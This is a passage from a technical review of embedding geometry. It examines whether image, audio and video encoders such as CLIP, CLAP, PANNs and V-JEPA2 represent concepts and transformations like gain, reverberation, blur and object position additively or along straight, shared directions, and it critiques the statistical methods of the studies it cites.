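The proof depends mainly on stability, which is a far stronger condition than accurate generalisation. Without stability, an embedding can sit anywhere inside the correct decision region. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that linear classifiers separate perfectly, although a sum of per-concept vectors explains as little as 32 per cent of their variance. Good accuracy on new combinations therefore does not by itself imply additivity. The word "requires" in the title applies to an idealised form of generalisation in which retraining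 changes nothing.

To see how close real models come, the paper examines CLIP and its relatives, including SigLIP, and the DINO family, which learns from images without captions. The main datasets are rendered animals (PUG-Animal), simple coloured shapes (dSprites) and photographs of real objects (MPI3D). The paper estimates the vector for each concept value by averaging all embeddings that share that value. It then keeps only the directions that linear classifiers for the concepts use, equalises the variance along them, and computes how much variance the sum of vectors explains. Without equalising, a dominant concept can inflate the score. In one constructed example, an embedding with no information about one of its two concepts scores 0.991 before equalising and 0.564 after.

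The trained models score between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so about half the variance in these selected directions is not additive. This non-additive part is spread over many components, and a few extra directions would not capture it. Models with higher scores also classify unseen combinations more accurately, which fits the theory but can't establish which causes which.

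Vectors for different concepts have an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, so training seems to separate the concepts. They are still less separate than random directions in 768 dimensions, which would average about 0.03. Vectors for different values of the same concept average about 0.54, whereas they would average 1 if the values lay along a single line.

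Some of the concepts in these datasets, such as size, position and camera height, would be nuisances in another task. The theorem applies to them if the model supports stable, transferable classifiers for them. It does not apply to unlabelled variation, which Uselis and colleagues set aside as nuisance. Suppose an embedding puts the labelled concepts on perpendicular axes, and changes in loudness trace an arbitrary curve in additional coordinates, the same curve for every input. If every training combination appears at the same set of loudness levels, the widest-margin classifiers ignore those coordinates, and all three conditions hold however sharply the curve bends. The measurements would not detect the bend either, because they discard directions that the concept classifiers don't use.

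Even for a labelled factor, the proof covers only two values, so it doesn't show whether the path between them is straight. When a factor has many values, changing it moves every input's additive embedding along a copy of the same curve, which may have any shape. In the CLIP-type model that the paper plots, the embeddings of dSprites images follow nearly straight lines as size or vertical position changes, and a smooth curve in two dimensions as orientation changes.

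The topological problem also applies to orientation in dSprites. The dataset includes squares and ellipses at angles from 0 to just under 90 degrees. Turning a square by almost 90 degrees gives nearly the original image, but turning an ellipse that far does not. Exact additivity would require the same displacement for both shapes, so a continuous encoder cannot be exactly additive and also clearly encode the ellipse's orientation.

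## Parameter sweeps on audio embeddings

Sound effects are convenient for testing how an embedding responds to a transformation, because software can apply the same effect to thousands of recordings at an exact strength. Early work measured only how far the embeddings moved. In *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022), Srivastava, Wu and colleagues imitated the faults of outdoor microphones by filtering recordings of city noise, adding reverberation and changing the gain by 3 to 30 decibels. They compared the embeddings before and after with three distances. The one that best followed the loss of classification accuracy was the Fréchet audio distance, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of embeddings and computes

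‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀Σ₁)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set. They found the two networks they tested, OpenL3 and YAMNet, more robust to gain and reverberation than to filtering, and warned against relying on any single distance.

The first term of this formula is the squared length of the average displacement. If an effect added the same vector to every embedding, the covariances would match and the second term would be zero, so the first would account for all of the movement. Srivastava and colleagues report only the total, so their results don't show how much of the movement the recordings shared. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026), which sweeps noise, filtering, reverberation and pitch, has the same limitation. It finds that the network VGGish is highly sensitive to pitch shifts of only one or two semitones,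 while the speech recogniser Whisper is the least sensitive.

### Four effects on three networks

Deng and colleagues asked in which directions the embeddings move. They tested three networks:

- OpenL3, which learned to match sounds with video and produces 512 numbers per frame
- PANNs, a family of sound classifiers, with 2,048 numbers per file
- CLAP, which learned to match sounds with written descriptions, with 1,024 numbers per file

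The recordings came from IRMAS, a collection of 6,705 three-second music excerpts covering 11 instruments. Besides gain, the sweeps varied the cutoff of a low-pass filter from 18,333 down to 1,600 hertz, the reverberation software's room-size setting from 0.01 to 1.00 (almost its full range), and the bit depth of a bitcrusher from 15 down to 4. Bitcrushing distorts a sound by storing each sample with fewer bits.

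They first plotted the sweeps of ten recordings at a time with UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. Most paths for gain and reverberation were continuous, while low-pass filtering usually produced broken ones. The continuous paths looked almost straight but pointed in different directions for different recordings. This is weak evidence that the paths are straight or lack a shared direction in the embedding space, because UMAP does not preserve angles. It can straighten a curved path or make parallel paths point in different directions.

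Deng and colleagues used CCA in two ways as a quantitative test. The pooled version fits one readout per instrument and effect, using all of that instrument's recordings at every strength of the effect. The table gives the squared rank correlation between this readout and the effect's strength, averaged over the 11 instruments and multiplied by 100.

| Network | Low-pass filter | Reverberation | Bitcrushing | Gain |
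|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenL3 | 99.42 | 93.83 | 98.30 | 96.46 |
| PANNs | 92.64 | 89.06 | 69.64 | 97.90 |
| CLAP | 99.27 | 98.09 | 98.68 | 99.63 |

PANNs scores low on bitcrushing mainly because it is almost invariant to mild bitcrushing, an invariance most users would want. Deng and colleagues found that PANNs embeddings nearly coincide from about 10 bits upwards. If they coincided exactly at the six depths from 10 to 15 bits, the squared rank correlation could reach only about 0.77, even if the readout ordered the lower depths perfectly.

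The per-sample analysis fits a separate direction to each recording's sweep. The squared rank correlation was 1 for every recording, effect and network. The singular values of the set of directions fell slowly, so Deng and colleagues concluded that the displacements generally occupy a high-dimensional subspace and that the embeddings do not "globally linearize" the effects. In a further experiment, projecting out the estimated directions seldom made an instrument classifier more robust. Wang, Richard and McFee (2023), in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, had used similar projections to counter differences between datasets.

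### Twelve points in 512 dimensions

A per-sample correlation of 1 reveals almost nothing about the path, because of the overfitting described earlier. To reproduce the ranks of P strengths exactly, a direction u must satisfy

(x_p − x̄)·u = y_p − ȳ for p = 1, …, P,

where x_p is the embedding at strength p, y_p is its rank, and bars denote averages. The equations are redundant by one, because both sides sum to zero, so there are P − 1 constraints on d unknowns. For points in general position, a solution exists whenever P is at most d + 1.

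Deng and colleagues give the range of each sweep but not the number of strengths. Bitcrushing has twelve whole-number depths, from 4 to 15. For the other effects, the documentation they published with their code has only instructions for printing the number. According to the same documentation, extracting OpenL3 embeddings took 25 to 30 minutes per strength, so a sweep with more than 512 strengths would have taken about nine days of computing for each effect. Every sweep was almost certainly short enough to guarantee a perfect score.

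For example, PANNs embeddings nearly coincide above 10 bits. The pooled readout has trouble ordering them, but every per-sample readout still orders them perfectly by giving enormous weight to tiny differences.

The solution is also far from unique. With 12 strengths and 512 dimensions, the directions that fit perfectly form a family with 501 free dimensions, or 2,037 for PANNs. The software determines which of these directions the analysis returns. A common choice is the shortest vector, which at least lies in the span of the recording's movements in embedding space.

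### Spread-out readouts from a shared movement

Even the shortest solution can be almost perpendicular to the movement. Suppose an effect pushes every embedding along the same direction v, but the movement slows at high strengths, so position along v correlates at 0.95 with rank. Each embedding also strays from the line, each in a different direction, by 5 per cent of the typical distance between a point and the centre of the path. Then 99.75 per cent of the squared movement lies along v, so for practical purposes the effect has a shared direction.

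Position along v leaves about 10 per cent of the variance in rank unexplained. A perfect fit must explain the rest with the stray movements, which are so small that they need large weights. For a sweep of twelve strengths, the shortest vector that fits perfectly lies about 87 degrees from v. If different recordings stray in different directions, several hundred such vectors will be nearly unrelated, and their singular values will fall slowly. Deng and colleagues' test would then indicate many dimensions, even though the movement is almost entirely one-dimensional.

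Their inference is strictly valid. If each readout lies in the span of that recording's movements, and the readouts together span many dimensions, then the movements must span at least as many. But small irregularities are enough to make the movements span many dimensions in almost any trained network. Removing an effect by projection requires knowing which directions account for most of the movement.

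The comparison set also makes the singular values hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues compared the readouts with the clean embeddings, which shows whether the readouts are more spread out than music recordings, but not whether they are less spread out than unrelated directions. IRMAS has about 610 excerpts per instrument, and 610 random directions in 1,024 dimensions would have singular values that decline gradually to about 13 per cent of the largest. A readout curve well below this would indicate some shared structure, even if it fell more slowly than the curve for clean embeddings. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the figure's caption gives explained variances for the clean embeddings, and these are squared singular values, which fall faster.

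### Singular values of the displacements

A direct test would compute the singular value decomposition of the displacements f(Tₛx) − f(x) over a set of training recordings, without subtracting the mean, and measure how much of the squared length of new recordings' displacements the leading directions capture. Doing this separately at each strength would prevent the strongest settings from dominating. For the null, each displacement could be replaced with a vector of equal length that points from the embedding of one clean recording to that of an unrelated one. Such vectors already concentrate in the directions in which embeddings vary most, so they are a stricter baseline than random directions. The effect would have a shared direction if one direction captured nearly all of the squared length, or a shared low-dimensional subspace if a few dozen did, far fewer than for the null.

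Deng and colleagues already had most of what this requires. They ran PCA on the displacements to choose a direction for the projection experiment but did not publish the variances.

Cassini, Hain and Ragni (2025), in *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations*, published such figures for a different change, spoken emphasis. They took 3,732 pairs of synthetic utterances of the same word, by the same speaker in the same sentence, and subtracted the embedding of the neutral utterance from that of the emphasised one. In layer 7 of the speech network wav2vec 2.0, 402 principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in these displacements, compared with 308 for the embeddings of the neutral words.

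Cassini and colleagues nevertheless describe emphasis as a low-dimensional transformation. They point out that explained variance rises quickly over the leading components of the displacements, and that the displacements are better than the embeddings at predicting how much emphasis lengthened a word. But that prediction is not low-dimensional either, since it needed 341 components to reach 95 per cent of its best score. Their more convincing finding is that a linear classifier had great difficulty identifying the word from the displacement, which suggests that the displacement depends only weakly on the word. The dataset could also supply a good null. Most words occur without emphasis in several versions of the same sentence, so comparing their embeddings across those versions would show how much the embeddings vary for reasons other than emphasis.

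Even a complete spectrum for audio effects would settle the question for only some senses of "linearise". Deng and colleagues looked for a single direction or a low-dimensional subspace, and their negative conclusion applies to those two properties. They didn't fit a matrix from clean to processed embeddings, so linear equivariance remains possible. Their positive result shows a weaker property, that a readout can track an effect's strength across recordings.

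### Do the readouts work on new recordings?

Deng and colleagues do not state, in the paper or its documentation, whether they computed the pooled correlations on recordings held out from the fit. The code splits the files into training and test sets, but the instructions for the correlations do not mention the split. This matters because the networks' embeddings have up to 2,048 dimensions, while each instrument has only about 610 recordings.

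CLAP's result for gain looks suspiciously good. If the gains were evenly spaced over the 45-decibel range, a squared correlation of 0.9963 would correspond to a typical error of about 0.8 decibels. But the readout has to recover the change in level, not the level itself. A quiet recording at its original volume can be as loud as a loud recording turned down, so a readout this accurate must account for each recording's starting level. With 1,024 weights and 610 recordings, a fit can cancel the differences between starting levels exactly, but only for the recordings in the fit. Unless all the excerpts started at nearly the same level, some of the accuracy may be memorisation.

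In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) report held-out tests that support the existence of linear readouts, though with lower accuracy. They used a different CLAP model, with 512 dimensions, and five datasets of noise, single notes, speech and music. They set each clip to a random loudness or reverberation time, trained linear readouts, and tested them on new clips, keeping songs, speakers and instruments separate between training and test clips where the dataset had them. R-squared was between 0.76 and 0.99 for loudness and between 0.67 and 0.95 for reverberation time. Excluding white noise, the average error for loudness was 2.1 to 3.5 decibels.

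They repeated the test on speech with eight other models. Even nonlinear readouts could not recover loudness from wav2vec 2.0, WavLM-Large or the music model MERT, because these networks normalise the signal's amplitude before or during encoding. A user who wants to ignore loudness can choose one of them. Microsoft's CLAP had an R-squared of 0.54 in its 2022 version and 0.93 in its 2023 version. Deng and colleagues say their CLAP has the same architecture as PANNs, which is true of the 2022 version, but their published code loads the 2023 version. Their CLAP results therefore probably apply to the newer network.

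Martel and colleagues also report that the spectral centroid, a measure of a sound's brightness in hertz, has no usable linear readout in most datasets and must lie on a curved surface, but their own results make this doubtful. For white noise, a linear readout of the logarithm of the centroid reached an R-squared of 0.97. The intended centroids were spread evenly from 500 to 5,000 hertz, a range over which frequency and its logarithm have a correlation of 0.96. Rescaling this readout should therefore explain more than 80 per cent of the variance in hertz. Yet the readout they trained on hertz did far worse than always predicting the mean.

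Incomplete training is a more likely cause. The optimiser changes each weight by roughly 0.001 per step, and it took at most about 14,000 steps on the speech dataset, so no weight could grow much beyond 14. The targets were in the hundreds or thousands of hertz, and the paper mentions no rescaling. The same problem may explain why loudness seemed to need so much training data. With 4,200 examples, the loudness readout had an average error of 17.6 decibels, while always guessing the middle of the range would have given an average error of 7.5 decibels.

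Martel and colleagues then measured the angles between readouts from different datasets. Loudness readouts were 53 to 73 degrees apart, compared with about 88 degrees for random directions. The researchers suggest that a change in gain moves embeddings in much the same way whatever the content. The angles can't establish this, because a readout's weights also depend on the other variation it has to cancel, as in the example from Haufe and colleagues. Speech and music contain different variation, so their readouts could differ even if gain moved both along the same line. Multiplying each readout by its dataset's covariance matrix, or subtracting the clean embeddings, would allow a fairer comparison.

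### Large displacements and small losses

A change in an embedding may not matter to a user if it is in directions that the classifier ignores. In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) added background sounds to speech and measured both the cosine distance between the old and new embeddings and the loss of accuracy on four tasks. When the sounds lasted throughout the recording, seven sounds ranked in much the same order on both measures, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88.

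The agreement disappeared when the same sounds fell in the pauses between words. Moderate noise in pauses usually displaced the embeddings further than noise during speech, but did less harm. With continuous sounds 20 decibels below the speech, a speech recogniser's error rate rose by 5.6 percentage points when the sounds overlapped words and by 0.5 when they fell in pauses. In five of the encoders, even noise in the pauses that was 24 to 34 decibels below the room's background moved the embedding as far as it moved when the same actor repeated the sentence.

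Kovalev and Manocha offer an explanation based on the direction of the displacement. A linear classifier with weights w changes its score by w·(e′ − e) when the embedding moves from e to e′, so a displacement perpendicular to w has no effect, however long it is. They did not measure these angles. Speech recognition also has a simpler explanation. A recogniser processes the frames in order, and noise in a pause mainly disturbs frames that contain no words, while the averaged embedding gives every frame equal weight. The noise still affected the embeddings of speech frames it did not overlap, because these networks carry information across time. Averaging only those frames gave a displacement of about 28 per cent of the full one.

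The size of an embedding's shift is an equally poor guide to whether a readout exists. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations*, simulated sounds in rooms and changed either the source or the room. They scored how far the embeddings of 13 encoders moved as (1 − c)/(1 − μ), where c is the cosine similarity between the two versions of a scene and μ is the average similarity between unrelated scenes. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means that the two versions are as different as unrelated scenes are on average. In nearly all the encoders, changing the source moved the embedding further than changing the room. But the source factors include the kind of sound as well as its position, and replacing a sound is arguably a much bigger change than altering the walls around it.

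Their comparison between encoders avoids this difficulty because every encoder received the same changes. The embeddings from GRAM-F and EINv2, two of the encoders with the best linear readouts, moved relatively little, while those from SFD and BANC, which had weak readouts, moved a lot. For a readout to be good, the factor must move the embedding consistently along the readout direction, and by more than unrelated variation does. An encoder whose embeddings also vary widely for unrelated reasons can therefore have large displacements and still give a poor estimate of the factor.

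Plots of trajectories can mislead in the same way. In *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models*, Katsis, Lyberatos and colleagues (2025) applied six effects at ten levels and plotted the embeddings with UMAP, using only the 25 coordinates most useful for predicting emotion. CLAP's embeddings moved far and in an orderly way, while MERT's stayed close together, so the researchers judged MERT more robust. But on the piano dataset they plotted, increasing distortion from the lowest to the highest level reduced F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 0.39 for MERT and 0.35 for CLAP. Chorus was one of the effects that moved CLAP's embeddings furthest, yet it reduced F1 by 0.07 for CLAP and 0.11 for MERT.

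These studies examine only the final output or a weighted mixture of layers. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) varies the amount of reverberation and measures the response of every layer of MUSE, a network that removes noise from speech. The early layers changed little even under heavy reverberation, and the deeper ones changed more. Across layers, sensitivity to reverberation had a rank correlation of 0.84 with sensitivity to noise, so largely the same layers in this network respond to both.

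### The same effect on different instruments

Many effects change different recordings in different ways, even before a network processes them. A compressor, for example, reduces the loud parts of a signal, so it alters drums and vocals differently. *Exploring the Design Space of Representation Learning for Audio Transformations* (Lee, Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why no embedding can completely separate an effect from the sound it acts on. Of the effects in Deng and colleagues' sweeps, gain is the most likely to have a shared direction, because it already has one in log spectrograms. The changes made by reverberation and bitcrushing depend more on the signal.

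Lee and colleagues tested whether existing embeddings group sounds by effect. The task was to pick, from 20 candidates, the recording with the same effect as a given recording. In the hardest version, the correct candidate came from a different instrument, and the other 19 were versions of the original recording with different effects. CLAP, MERT, VGGish and PANNs were correct between 1.0 and 2.6 per cent of the time, below the 5 per cent expected by chance. The content of a recording evidently influences its embedding far more than the effect does.

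This failure doesn't rule out a shared direction, because the search could fail even if every effect added exactly the same vector to every recording. If two instruments lie ten units apart and each effect moves an embedding by one unit, the 19 wrong candidates are at most two units from the query, while the right one is about ten units away. Comparing displacements would test for a shared direction, but it requires the unprocessed recordings.

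Lee and colleagues came close to such a search by training their own network to recognise effects. On the hardest task, their best versions reached about 49 per cent when given only the processed sound. A version also given the embedding of the unprocessed recording reached 86 per cent. Effects therefore leave a recognisable trace relative to the clean sound, across instruments. But extracting that trace took a trained nonlinear network, so the trace may not be a single direction or even a linear map.

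*Equivariant Music Transformer* (Guo and Dixon, 2026) reports that standard music transformers give uncorrelated representations to a passage and its transposed or time-shifted copy, and that this worsens with larger models and longer training. These models are therefore far from invariant to changes in pitch and timing. They could still be linearly equivariant, because a matrix that rotates every vector by a right angle would also produce uncorrelated pairs.

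### From metal to wood

The best evidence for straight paths comes from synthetic percussion. In *Sobolev Norms in Neural Embeddings Measure Audio Morphing Regularity*, Chasle Cauchy, Tailleur and colleagues (2026) used a physical model of a vibrating plate whose frequency-dependent damping makes it sound more like metal or more like wood. They drew 1,000 settings of pitch, duration and shape, and for each one varied only the damping, in equal logarithmic steps. They measured how far each path of embeddings deviated from a straight line with evenly spaced points.

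They divided this deviation by its average for paths through unrelated random sounds. The largest MERT model had the lowest ratio, 0.06. The ratio was 0.12 for two smaller MERT models, 0.15 to 0.23 for three versions of CLAP, 0.18 for a traditional hand-designed description of timbre, and 0.23 for VGGish. The largest MERT model also scored best, at 0.02, on a second measure that penalises uneven steps as well as deviation. Chasle Cauchy and colleagues infer that newer and larger networks represent the change more regularly.

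The ranking may partly reflect how strongly each network responds to damping and how widely it spreads random sounds, not only how straight its paths are. A network that barely responds to damping would have very short paths, which can't stray far from a straight line, and a network that spreads random sounds widely would have a large denominator. Dividing by the distance between the two ends of each path instead would avoid both problems. The largest MERT model also has independent evidence of straightness, because the directions from the start of a path to its intermediate points almost coincided with the direction to its end. Chasle Cauchy and colleagues do not report these angles for the other networks.

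The result shows nearly straight paths for one network, one parameter and one family of synthetic sounds. It doesn't show that the paths share a direction, because each was compared with its own straight line, and straight paths can point in different directions. The existing data could test this, since every path runs from a metallic sound to a wooden one with the same change in damping. Subtracting the first embedding from the last on each path gives 1,000 displacements, and their singular values would show how many directions they share.

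## Parameter sweeps on image encoders

A researcher can change one property of one object in an image and keep everything else fixed. Software can render a scene many times while one factor, such as the position of a block, changes in small steps, or it can edit a photograph by a known amount. The researcher embeds every frame and measures how far the path of embeddings bends, how quickly its direction turns, and how many dimensions the displacements from many scenes span together. Mathieu Aubry and Bryan Russell took a similar approach in 2015, rendering 3D models and using principal component analysis to study how convolutional networks respond to viewpoint, lighting, colour and object style.

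A simpler test is whether a transformation leaves a detectable trace in the embedding. *Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) applied 30 transformations to photographs, including blur, noise and hue shifts, and trained a small network to identify the transformation from a frozen embedding. Across six embeddings, the network was right 93 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent by chance, even though some classes differed only in strength, such as low and medium motion blur. These embeddings are therefore far from invariant to the transformations. But the network had a hidden layer, so it needed only that differently transformed images end up in different regions of the embedding space, even if the paths there are curved.

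Very fine sweeps are also difficult because shifting an image by one pixel can change its embedding enough to give it a different nearest neighbour. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, moved the crop by one pixel, and checked whether its nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class changed. With DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changed the neighbour 15 per cent of the time, and the worst one-pixel shift changed it for 38 per cent of images. The figures for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, were 18 and 43 per cent.

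Embeddings of same-class images can lie so close together that a tiny movement changes which one is nearest. DINOv2's predicted class changed for only 7 per cent of images under the worst shift. The nearest-neighbour test therefore doesn't measure the length or direction of the displacement. Its results do raise the possibility that embeddings move erratically as the image shifts from one pixel to the next, which would inflate the turning angles of a fine sweep.

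### Moving a block in a simulated scene

LeWorldModel is a small network that predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts. Its encoder turns an image into 192 numbers. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied a version trained on Push-T, a flat simulated scene in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block. They re-rendered 4,000 scenes, each time changing only the agent's position, the block's position or the block's angle.

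Moving the block by one pixel moved the embedding by 0.82 on average, while moving the agent by one pixel moved it by 0.28. The median distance between embeddings of unrelated scenes was 19.7. The embeddings use about 101 dimensions. Capturing 90 per cent of the response across scenes took 52 of these for block position, 39 for block angle and 55 for agent position.

Those 52 dimensions contain 57 per cent of the ordinary variation between scenes, so the response to the block is more concentrated than variation in general. Projecting them out would still remove that variation, along with 60 per cent of the response to the agent. The two objects are much easier to separate within a single scene, where their displacements are nearly perpendicular, with a median absolute cosine between 0.12 and 0.21. Unlike a fixed projection, a correction fitted to each scene could exploit this.

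Bhosikar and colleagues then compared each displacement with the direction in which the embedding starts to move. If the path were straight, the cosine between the two would be 1 at every distance.

| Change to the block | Cosine with the starting direction |
|---|---|
| Shift of 2 to 4 pixels | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Shift of 8 pixels | 0.82 |
| Shift of 16 pixels | 0.65 |
| Shift of 32 pixels | 0.28 |
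| Rotation of 5 degrees | 0.93 |
| Rotation of 45 degrees | 0.30 |

At 32 pixels, the starting direction accounts for only 8 per cent of the displacement's squared length. The distances also indicate that the path bends strongly. A 32-pixel shift moves the embedding about 17 units, which is 88 per cent of the typical distance between unrelated scenes. If each pixel of the shift adds the average 0.82 units, the path is 26 units long, giving an arc-to-chord ratio of 1.5, almost that of a half-circle. Among scenes with similar block angles, the rank correlation between embedding distance and block distance was 0.47 for blocks up to about 16 pixels apart and 0.02 beyond that.

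Smooth bending explains only part of the misalignment. On a smooth curve, the gap between the cosine and 1 grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so a cosine of 0.82 at 8 pixels would imply about 0.99 at 2 pixels and more than 0.95 at 4. The measured values are lower, which suggests that the embedding also jitters at the scale of single pixels.

The same jitter may explain most of the agent's misalignment, because the agent's cosine stays near 0.88 out to 16 pixels. The agent's path is therefore nearly straight within each scene, but its direction differs between scenes, so agent position needs more dimensions across scenes than anything else in the study.

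LeWorldModel shows that a factor can dominate the distances between embeddings without having a fixed axis or a small subspace of its own. The embedding still contains the block's position, since a small nonlinear network recovered it with a median error of 1.2 pixels.

The dimension counts are unlikely to carry over to large encoders, because LeWorldModel's training makes curvature almost unavoidable. It penalises any departure of the embeddings from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions. But five numbers describe a Push-T scene completely: two for the agent's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. A linear function of five numbers spans at most five dimensions, so the encoder has to curve the set of embeddings to spread it over about 101. CLIP and DINOv2 train without this penalty, on photographs that vary in far more than five ways.

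### Brightness, hue and object colour

V-JEPA2-G is a much larger encoder, with 1,408 outputs, that was trained on video to predict its own embeddings of hidden parts of a clip. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) ran an exploratory sweep on this encoder with videos of 38 simulated scenes. They reduced the brightness to 85, 65 and 45 per cent, rotated all hues by 15, 45 and 90 degrees, and recoloured selected objects by 45, 90 and 180 degrees.

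| Change | Straightness | Effective rank | Alignment | Alignment of mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening | 0.91 | 5.4 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hue rotation | 0.69 | 9.8 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Recolouring objects | 0.55 | 13.7 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Straightness is the reciprocal of the arc-to-chord ratio, and the effective rank is the entropy count for displacements pooled over scenes and strengths. To measure alignment, Hristov and colleagues scaled each displacement at the strongest setting to length 1, then averaged the cosines between these displacements and their mean direction. For the mismatched pairs, they subtracted the clean embedding of one scene from the transformed embedding of another.

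Some of the differences between the rows are already present in the pixels. Multiplying every pixel by a constant moves an image in a straight line towards black, whereas rotating the hue moves each colour roughly around a circle. At the sampled strengths, a quarter-circle would have a straightness of 0.92 and a half-circle 0.68. The measured values for hue and recolouring are lower, so the network adds further curvature. In a smaller version of the model, recolouring scored 0.32, about the score for four points all equally far from one another. A finer sweep could only lower these scores.

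The alignment scores are more encouraging for projecting a factor out. An average cosine of 0.82 means the mean direction accounts for at least 0.82², or about two-thirds, of the squared length of the scaled displacements. For hue and recolouring, the minimums are 54 and 39 per cent. The effective ranks therefore reflect one large shared movement and many smaller ones.

The shared movement is even larger in VideoMAE2-G, an encoder trained to fill in hidden pixels. In a separate test on 57 scenes, its final-layer alignment for the strongest darkening was 0.97, compared with 0.33 for mismatched pairs. One direction therefore accounted for at least 93 per cent of the scaled movement. This is close to shared-direction linearity, but the test covers only one strength of darkening and doesn't show whether all video embeddings move the same distance.

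How far a transformation moves an embedding also depends on the layer. In V-JEPA2-G's first layer, the strongest darkening moved a video's embedding by 2.1 times the median cosine distance between unrelated videos, but in the final layer by only 0.08 times that distance. A linear classifier on an intermediate layer could still distinguish the clean, darkened, hue-rotated and recoloured versions with 98 per cent accuracy on new scenes.

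Projecting out these appearance changes would also remove some of the signal. The test videos come in pairs, one showing a physically possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object passing through a solid obstacle. In V-JEPA2-G's final layer, the four leading directions of the appearance changes contained 6 per cent of the squared difference between the videos in a pair, and the leading eight contained 15 per cent. Four random directions would contain 0.3 per cent, and eight would contain 0.6 per cent.

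### A contest that one direction could not win

In *DiRGeo*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) tested CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised image classifier on ordinary photographs. They made ten-frame sequences in which a photograph became more blurred, noisy, compressed or tinted, or changed in brightness. In other sequences, an object entered the picture, grew or changed colour. For each kind of change, they trained a small network to predict the direction of the next step from the current embedding. The network predicted this direction better than a single constant direction did in all 170 combinations of change and embedding.

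This result is weak evidence against shared directions, because the scoring almost guarantees it. Ahtesham and Zhong counted how often a predicted direction agreed better with the actual step than with a step of the same length from another image's sequence. A constant direction is the same for every image, and both steps come from the same pool, so its score must stay close to 50 per cent whether the images share all of their movement or none of it. If 99 per cent of the squared movement were common to all images, and the embedding predicted the remaining 1 per cent, the learned network could still score 100 per cent.

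The network's own scores ranged from 76 to 100 per cent for changes to the whole image, and from 57 to 78 per cent for changes to an object. Images therefore depart from the average direction in systematic ways that depend on where their embeddings are. To measure the size of these departures, one would have to calculate how much of the displacement's squared length the constant direction captures, as the alignment scores do for video.

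### Do generated transitions curve in CLIP?

Image generators can make changes that simple edits cannot, such as ageing a person. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) used the text-to-image model SDXL to generate images at equal steps between the text embeddings of two concepts, such as "person" and "old person", keeping the initial random noise fixed. They then embedded the images from 700 such transitions with CLIP.

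| Measure | Average over 700 paths | Straight, evenly spaced path |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between successive steps | −0.47 | 1 |
| Distance between the ends divided by path length | 0.17 | 1 |
| Share of variance on the first principal component | 0.34 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square distance from evenly spaced points on the chord | 0.43 | 0 |

Skierś and colleagues conclude that a uniform movement in the generator follows a strongly curved path in CLIP, and that equal steps in one model are unequal in the other. Unequal steps can't explain most of the table, however, because points that move along a straight line at varying speed, without turning back, still score 1 on the step cosine, the length ratio and the share of variance. The varying speed changes only their distance from the evenly spaced points.

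Smooth curvature doesn't fit either. Small successive steps along a smooth curve point in nearly the same direction, so their average cosine is positive however far the curve eventually turns. A value of −0.47 corresponds to an angle of 118 degrees, close to the 120 degrees that independent noise in each frame would produce, so the embeddings seem to be jumping back and forth.

A straight path with added noise can reproduce much of the table. The paper doesn't state how many frames each transition had, so this example assumes twelve, evenly spaced on a line and then displaced by independent noise. Noise strong enough to bring the average step cosine down to −0.47 also reduces the ratio of end-to-end distance to path length to 0.17. The first principal component would then account for about 41 per cent of the variance. The measured share is 34 per cent, so the underlying path may also bend,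 but probably much less than a ratio of 0.17 suggests.

The jitter could come from the generator, if small changes in the text embedding rearrange the pose or the background, or from CLIP, if nearly identical images receive quite different embeddings. Skierś and colleagues describe the images in their example as perceptually smooth, which makes CLIP the more likely source. Embedding the same frames with a second, unrelated encoder would be a better test, because jumps in the images should appear in both sets of embeddings at the same frames.

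Another option is to edit a photograph directly instead of using a generator. In *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the colour temperature of "The Dress", the 2015 photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. They went from 3,000 to 10,000 kelvin in 75 steps and embedded each version with CLIP. For each version, they divided the change in the embedding path's direction by the length of the step, which on a smooth path gives a curvature that does not depend on how fast the embedding moves.

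The curvature peaked at 73 near 6,473 kelvin, close to standard daylight. At that point, the path briefly turned as tightly as a circle of radius 0.014. The lowest possible curvature for embeddings scaled to unit length is 1. For a computer-generated picture of another dress, the highest peak was 35. The researchers interpret the peak of 73 as CLIP's version of the switch between the two ways of seeing the dress.

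One photograph and one control are too few to establish that. Dividing by the step length also magnifies noise where the embedding moves slowly, though the researchers reduced this by smoothing the embeddings first. Still, the sweep shows that CLIP's path can turn sharply even when the edit is simple and no generator is involved.

### Photometric and geometric changes

Photometric changes alter the colours or sharpness of an image, while geometric changes move, scale or turn what it shows. Ahtesham and Zhong also tested whether the learned direction pointed forwards rather than backwards along each step of their sequences, which allows a rough comparison of the two. In the encoders' last layers, it pointed forwards for more than 99 per cent of steps when the photograph became more blurred, 68 to 75 per cent when an object grew, and 64 to 71 per cent when one entered the picture.

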